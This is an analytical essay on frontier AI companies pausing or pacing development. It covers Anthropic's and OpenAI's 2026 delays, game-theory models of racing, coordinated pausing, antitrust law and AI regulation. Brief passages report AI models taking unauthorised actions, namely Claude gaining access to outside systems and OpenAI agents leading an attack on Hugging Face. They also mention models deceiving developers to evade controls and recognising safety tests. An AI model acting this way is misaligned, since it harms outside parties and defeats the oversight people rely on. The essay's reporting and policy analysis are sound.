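Anthropic has tried to protect its leaders from investors. It went public on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion, in what WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* calls the largest initial public offering on record. Public shareholders have almost no control, as Fortune explained in an October article on the company's share structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.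 The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

An impatient investor therefore can't outvote the founders, and the trust could in principle replace directors who ignored a danger. But neither the trust nor the founders have to slow anything down, and the trust already existed when the board dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic still needs money for chips, and its employees own shares, so a falling share price could put pressure on managers even without a shareholder vote.

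### The dispute with the Pentagon

A few days after weakening its policy, Anthropic defied a very powerful customer, the Department of Defense, by refusing to supply Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In response, the department stopped using the model and labeled the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic kept to its principle, but within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics cited by Axios thought the agreement left room for broad military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

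Anthropic benefited somewhat from its restraint. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, which suggests that some consumers will favour a company for saying no. They can do that only when a refusal is public and easy to understand, and few customers would ever hear that a company had postponed an internal training run.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies were to blame for the race because they had spent years stalling broad regulation. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

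### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back a model in 2026. OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described as possibly the first time a frontier company had slowed progress on its own model because of hacking risks. Anthropic had earlier kept its Mythos model from general release for about four months, but that delayed the sale of a finished model.

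| Period in 2026 | What the company held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of Mythos to the public | Selected partners had access first |
| July and August | OpenAI: two weeks of training on models meant for release, its largest planned run of that kind, and research that did not meet new security rules | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Around August | Anthropic: some training and work on new product features | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
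| From November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model until January at the earliest, and general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improve | Smaller-scale research; Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer pause to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. The Astra decision is the better evidence that a framework can work, because OpenAI acted before that model had harmed anyone.

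OpenAI estimates that the monitoring in its new safeguards adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. Staff are supposed to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is narrower than a promise to stop developing dangerous models, but employees can follow it without asking the board to give up a product.

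Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached the Critical thresholds. The changes OpenAI announced in August made the rules stricter, but the company was revising them just as they started to restrict it, and nobody outside could have stopped it from loosening them.

Anthropic paused some AI training over the summer after Claude models were found to have gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026)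 that such pauses were a good first step, but he wanted pacing that was predictable and that others could verify. He said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

The November delay was different because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated groups of computers.

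Outsiders can do little to verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. The blogger concludes that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between large training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's staff inside the company might be able to confirm the dates, but Anthropic has not said that anyone will.

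Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not regard six weeks as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence of anything more, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### How six weeks can shrink to three days

Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated a far smaller delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

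The number is small because the delay applies only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. Meanwhile, researchers keep looking for methods that get more capability from the same compute, and they keep improving existing models through later stages of training. When the postponed run begins in January, it can use what they have learned since November. The finished model may be more capable than the one Anthropic would have started in the autumn.

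In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call such stored-up progress an overhang. The paper assesses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree to limit how good their models become during pretraining. If research on methods continues under such a limit, a company can catch up very quickly once the limit ends. They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

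Anthropic permanently loses only the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. If research goes 6% more slowly without this help for 42 days, the company loses about two and a half days of progress (42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5), even though the training run starts six weeks late. The 6% is illustrative, and the project's own estimate comes from a simulation of AI development.

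Anthropic's other experiment sounds smaller but could matter more. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The restriction limits the use of AI to speed up AI research, and it applies again with every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The benefit depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which research counts as safety work, since much of what makes a model reliable also makes it more useful.

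Forecasts of this kind are uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) said that their original method for predicting when AI would automate programming had "huge weaknesses", and they added other methods. The AI Futures Project itself wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Amodei expects continuing research to offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it. He and Lifland could both be right, because the next Claude might arrive weeks late without much changing the date when AI first becomes dangerous.

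The estimate also measures only time. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from copying the model's weights, which would be valuable even if it didn't change when capabilities arrived. But it would be a mistake to count the delay as six extra weeks for legislators to act.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders believe that AI can be dangerous and build it anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) justifies this with what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful. Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they have to match its practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

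Rivals have followed Anthropic at times. OpenAI published a safety framework soon after Anthropic did, and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators after Amodei had, though OpenAI gave its evaluators narrower terms than Anthropic gave METR. Competition has also discouraged restraint. In February 2026, Anthropic cited its rivals' speed as a reason for dropping its own promise.

Amodei admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic gets others to join two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up AI. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place.

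A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a simple argument for Anthropic staying in the AI race. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, taking part raises the overall chance from 60% to 70%.

This calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make anyone hurry. If the added competition lowers both figures by 15 percentage points, the overall chance falls to 55%, and Anthropic would have done better to stay out. With a reduction of 10 points, the two choices are equal. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, and Anthropic's staff, who have careers and shares in the company, are poorly placed to estimate it impartially.

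Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this or why he would then stop. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy partly addressed these questions by setting thresholds beyond which the company promised not to train a model without adequate safeguards, though it could always revise that promise.

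## Competition between developers and ways out of it

A company that won't pause alone might pause if its rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult if the competitors want it.

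A developer who fears advanced AI still has a reason to race. The first company to build it gains most of the rewards, but a catastrophe would hurt every company, including the careful ones. A developer that slows down gives up its own chance of winning and removes only its own share of the danger. Economists and philosophers have modeled this reasoning, which helps identify the assumptions it depends on.

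### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

The best-known model comes from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

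A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is close to zero, the team that takes the most risk wins and nobody takes precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster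 by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams take more risks than strong ones, though the strongest team still wins. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. The leader sets its safety at that margin divided by *e*, also capped at 1, which is just low enough that the second team has nothing to gain by taking more risks to overtake it.

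With *μ* = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity always increases the danger. Extra teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

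Ignorance of capabilities is safest because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. If the leader is ahead by only 0.1 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which gives a 90% chance of disaster. The leading AI companies are a few months apart and can study each other's products, so their situation is probably closer to public information than to ignorance.

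The percentages depend on arbitrary units, so they are useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down after seeing a rival do so. This assumption rules out most of the ways companies might cooperate.

### The number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

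As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms themselves, but they still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

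Below the critical number of firms, giving each firm more resources makes catastrophe less likely, because the firm can pursue both speed and safety. Above it, more resources make catastrophe more likely. Limiting access to chips could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

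That advice rests partly on the assumption that splitting an industry into more firms leaves its total resources unchanged. But a new AI company usually brings in new investors' money, some of which could pay for safety research. Merging companies also concentrates power. Cotra fears a company on which armies and police forces depend, and this concern would become more pressing if only one or two companies could fill that role.

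### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two firms are competing for a prize worth 100. If both move at the same pace, whether fast or slow, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. One racing firm creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm an amount *L*, and a second racing firm raises the chance to 12%. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe. Each firm's expected payoff is then:

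| The firm's own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 20 − 0.10*L* |
| Race | 80 − 0.10*L* | 50 − 0.12*L* |

When the rival holds back, a developer that races gains 30 in expected prize money but loses 0.10*L*, so racing pays only if *L* is below 300. When the rival races, the developer still gains 30 by racing but loses only 0.02*L*, because the rival has already created most of the danger. Racing then pays as long as *L* is below 1,500.

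If *L* is below 300, each firm does best by racing, whatever the other does. Both would be better off if neither raced, since each would get 50 instead of 50 − 0.12*L*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the companies' situation in July 2026. Promises do not solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

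When *L* is between 300 and 1,500, each firm wants to do whatever the other does. Racing together and holding back together are both stable, since neither firm gains by changing course alone. Both firms prefer to hold back together, so each needs assurance that the other will hold back. At *L* = 1,000, a firm should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 87.5% likely to race. Above 1,500, holding back is best even if the rival races.

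Whether the firms face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of mutual assurance therefore depends on how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. A firm that thinks the risks are only a tenth as large, at 1% and 1.2%, will race whatever its rival does unless *L* exceeds 3,000. One such firm is enough to start a race that a worried rival would rather avoid. If *L* is 1,000 for both, the sceptical firm races, and the worried firm's best reply is to race too, because its expected payoff is then −70 instead of −80.

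*L* also measures the loss to the firm, not to humanity. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however many people a catastrophe kills, so a company run purely for them might have an *L* below 300. Its executives should have a much higher *L*, because in the worst case they would die along with everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recommends making companies liable for the harm they cause, which would raise *L*, though only up to what a company or its insurer could pay.

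That paper also disputes the idea that a large enough danger will make everyone hold back. It identifies a "suicide region" in which firms invest and release AI as fast as possible, even though they expect to end up worse off, because the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Similarly, in the two-firm example, if the second racer adds nothing to the risk, racing is the best reply to a racing rival however large *L* is, although it could still be stable for both firms to hold back.

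*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, by contrast, that people who see a prisoner's dilemma overestimate the benefits of winning and neglect how racing provokes opponents to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk. Both sides can calculate correctly and still disagree because they use different estimates.

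### Firms that can watch each other

The same pattern appears when firms can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits forever is possible only if capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. At low levels of risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate levels both racing and pacing are, and at high levels only pacing is. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing.

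Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can develop a model for months before its rival finds out can build a larger lead, so cheating becomes more tempting. If firms can react to what they learn, knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model chose only once and could not react. A company that publishes its benchmark scores and conceals its training runs may give its rivals information that increases the danger without showing them whether it has stopped.

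Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, examines competing firms that cannot restart once they stop. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes. Faster news prevents an endless race, but each firm would still prefer to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Somewhat faster detection can make matters worse at first, because firms lose less by waiting for proof.

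### When customers reward safety and when they do not

In some markets safety wins customers, although all these models assume that it reduces a company's lead. When the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP published its first ratings in 1997, carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars. Volvo earned four stars five months later, and other carmakers followed because buyers could compare the results and knew they might be in a crash themselves.

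*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. A business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files. But the paper finds that companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, and it cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can't judge how well a company has guarded against a catastrophe that has never happened, and most of the victims would not be customers.

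A company can profit for years by cutting corners where buyers cannot see, as Volkswagen did. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. In the first half of 2015 it overtook Toyota as the largest carmaker, a few months before American regulators exposed the fraud. The scandal has since cost it more than €30 billion.

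Boeing's case is closer to a race. In 2011, while Airbus was collecting orders for a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It added software that could force the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Airlines ordered about 5,000 of the planes. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led regulators around the world to ground the plane.

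Boeing had only one large competitor, so having few firms does not guarantee caution. Volkswagen and Boeing both benefited for years before they were punished, and both survived to compensate their victims and change their practices. A developer whose AI escaped human control might never be punished, so the eventual punishment of Volkswagen and Boeing is less reassuring than it looks. However, AI executives who believe their own warnings expect to be among the victims, unlike the managers of those two companies, and that is a real reason to expect more restraint from them.

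### Whether worried companies could simply stop

The AI Daily Brief newsletter's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) repeats Sinofsky's objection that worried companies could simply stop. Whether stopping would help depends on what their rivals do next.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company changes who leads the race and may let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, mostly accepts this argument. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

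The two-firm example gives the companies' critics some support. With *L* at 1,000 and a rival racing, stopping lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 10% and leaves the firm worse off by 10. If the firm also counted harm to outsiders, it should stop once that harm exceeded 500, half of its own potential loss. Above that level, a company that says it is working for humanity can justify racing only by claiming, as Anthropic's defenders do, that a rival would be more dangerous in its place. Its competitors may each believe the same about themselves, and they can't all be right.

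Stopping first could also persuade a rival to stop. At *L* = 1,000, a firm that sees its competitor stop for good earns 50 by holding back and expects to lose 20 by racing on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower pace, the others should slow down too. But the commitment has to be visible and hard to reverse, and the other companies have to share the first one's fears. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in the summer of 2026 after discovering problems with their own models, so those pauses are little evidence of whether one company's restraint would lead others to slow down.

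### Pausing together when tests show danger

Companies could instead agree in advance on what would make them all pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how this might work. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only after the model meets a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the test it failed.

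Under this scheme, when OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026, its rivals would have had to pause similar models. They would have lost time, but OpenAI would not have had to worry that being honest about its results would make it fall behind.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Felstead assesses the risk that each of the private ones would break competition law.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Main weakness | Legal risk |
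|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Companies can ignore it when a lot of money is at stake | Low |
| Companies sign a contract with each other | The other companies, through penalties | A company may prefer to pay the penalty | High |
| Each company signs with the same auditor | The auditor, which tests models and permits work to resume | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power | Medium |
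| The law requires a pause | A regulator | Slow to enact, and companies may lobby to weaken it | Largely disappears |

They think a shared auditor best combines benefit and practicality for now, and that the law should eventually require pauses. They acknowledge that companies might abuse the scheme. A leading developer could raise a false alarm to delay its competitors, and one that was behind could welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. Developers might also train models to pass the tests without making them safer.

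The scheme's greatest difficulty in 2026 is probably the trigger. Alaga and Schuett designed it mainly around tests of what a model can do, but the Hugging Face attack was alarming because of how OpenAI's agents behaved. The agreement would therefore need tests of behaviour, which a capable model may recognise as tests. It would also be hard to decide which models count as "similar", and companies would have to do so with billions of dollars at stake.

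### Amodei's September 2026 essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed coordination on a larger scale. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He wrote that current models were far more informative, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing, he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had.

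Dario Amodei's plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who could verify that any later promises were kept. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a later passage in which Amodei says that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method, since it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

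Rivals' support was quick but vague. Altman agreed that pacing was needed, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that Hassabis also backed a version of the plan.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This is a much weaker idea, and on Fudenberg and Koh's account it could do harm. Companies would keep building more capable models out of their rivals' sight, so each would have more reason to suspect the others of pulling ahead. Withholding the models would protect the public from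 their misuse but not from an accident inside a company, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* describes plans for an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told his staff that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. Such a body could agree on tests and on how to report incidents. Agreeing to limit the speed of development would do far more to control its pace, but it would also carry far more legal risk.

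Critics objected to the industry setting its own pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. The American Conservative warned that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel of large companies. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company might make the same proposal whether it feared catastrophe or competition. Its motives matter less if outsiders set the limits and check compliance, and if the limits are strictest for the leading companies.

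### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, without hearing any justification. A standard example is an agreement to limit output, which a joint pause could closely resemble.

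Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, treating it as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about risks as large as those of AI, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this. He also notes that the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable would also prove an illegal agreement. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he warned that fear of antitrust action might deter even joint safety testing.

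Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked documents and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies were already working together.

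The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were at legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They still have to show that an agreement existed. Praising a competitor's essay is not obviously a promise to delay a product, and Altman's and Musk's replies committed them to little. But even a weak case can be expensive to fight, and companies learn from this one that asking for permission may be used against them.

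Lehane said that the companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety. He and Amodei may both have been right, because they may have meant different kinds of cooperation. Comparing test methods does not reduce what anyone sells, but the waiver, as Miller describes it, would have let companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing exceptions such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offer only partial protection.

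An antitrust waiver had little support. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators, regulators and smaller technology companies feared it would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought developers had already proved they would not put safety first, and instead wanted regulation that applies before release. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts itself and gave neither their names nor their number, so their opinions are informed but can't be taken to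 represent the profession.

Several of the experts favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. A letter could arrive much sooner than a law and could set strict conditions. But it would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, so the companies would still face some of their current legal risk.

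Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. The law would also bind a confident competitor whose refusal to slow down could keep everyone else racing.

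## Making laws that bind AI companies

An AI law can bind every developer and still change very little. How much it restrains a frontier developer depends on whom it covers, what triggers its requirements, who inspects, who has the power to block a model, and what the penalties are for violations.

When a law's duties begin is especially important because companies use their best models internally before selling them. A law that applies only at release leaves that period unregulated. To cover it, legislators have to make the duties begin when training starts or when a company first uses the model internally, and give someone the power to stop that training or use.

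The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of any such law, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A review before release might therefore have examined one of the models involved, but OpenAI was running that model without the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible a day after finding evidence of it, so a legal deadline for reporting known incidents would have sped up the announcement by a day at most. A law could have prevented the attack only by making OpenAI contain and monitor its test properly, and could have exposed it much sooner only by requiring someone to check for such incidents.

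### Rules in Europe, California and New York

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Who checks | Power to block | Cost of a breach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
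| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A state office receives reports but does not routinely inspect | None | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | A new state office receives reports | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
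| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies, before release | None | None | In operation |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies that signed it | An auditor that each company hires | None | None | First deadlines on 31 December |

The European Union gives its regulator, the European Commission, the most power. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. But the Commission could not impose fines until 20 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code that covers a model's whole life and commits signatories to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The five days start when a company learns its model was involved, so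 the code would not have exposed the attack any sooner.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 or later. The proposal did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models.

California's law came closer to covering the attack. A large developer must publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use, and then follow it. However, the state can't reject a weak plan. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. A separate clause covers models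 that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents met that description.

New York's law resembles California's but gives companies only 72 hours to report. OpenAI would have met that deadline in July, because its problem was how long it took to discover the attack.

### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

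In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. President Trump's order of 2 June set up a broader voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the order also directed the Treasury and two security agencies to form a clearinghouse where companies and the government would find and fix software flaws.

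The government did not publish the framework for these reviews. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump in September to release it. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. But without the framework, outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet or whether the reviewers treat companies equally. The review system would also have missed the unreleased July prototype.

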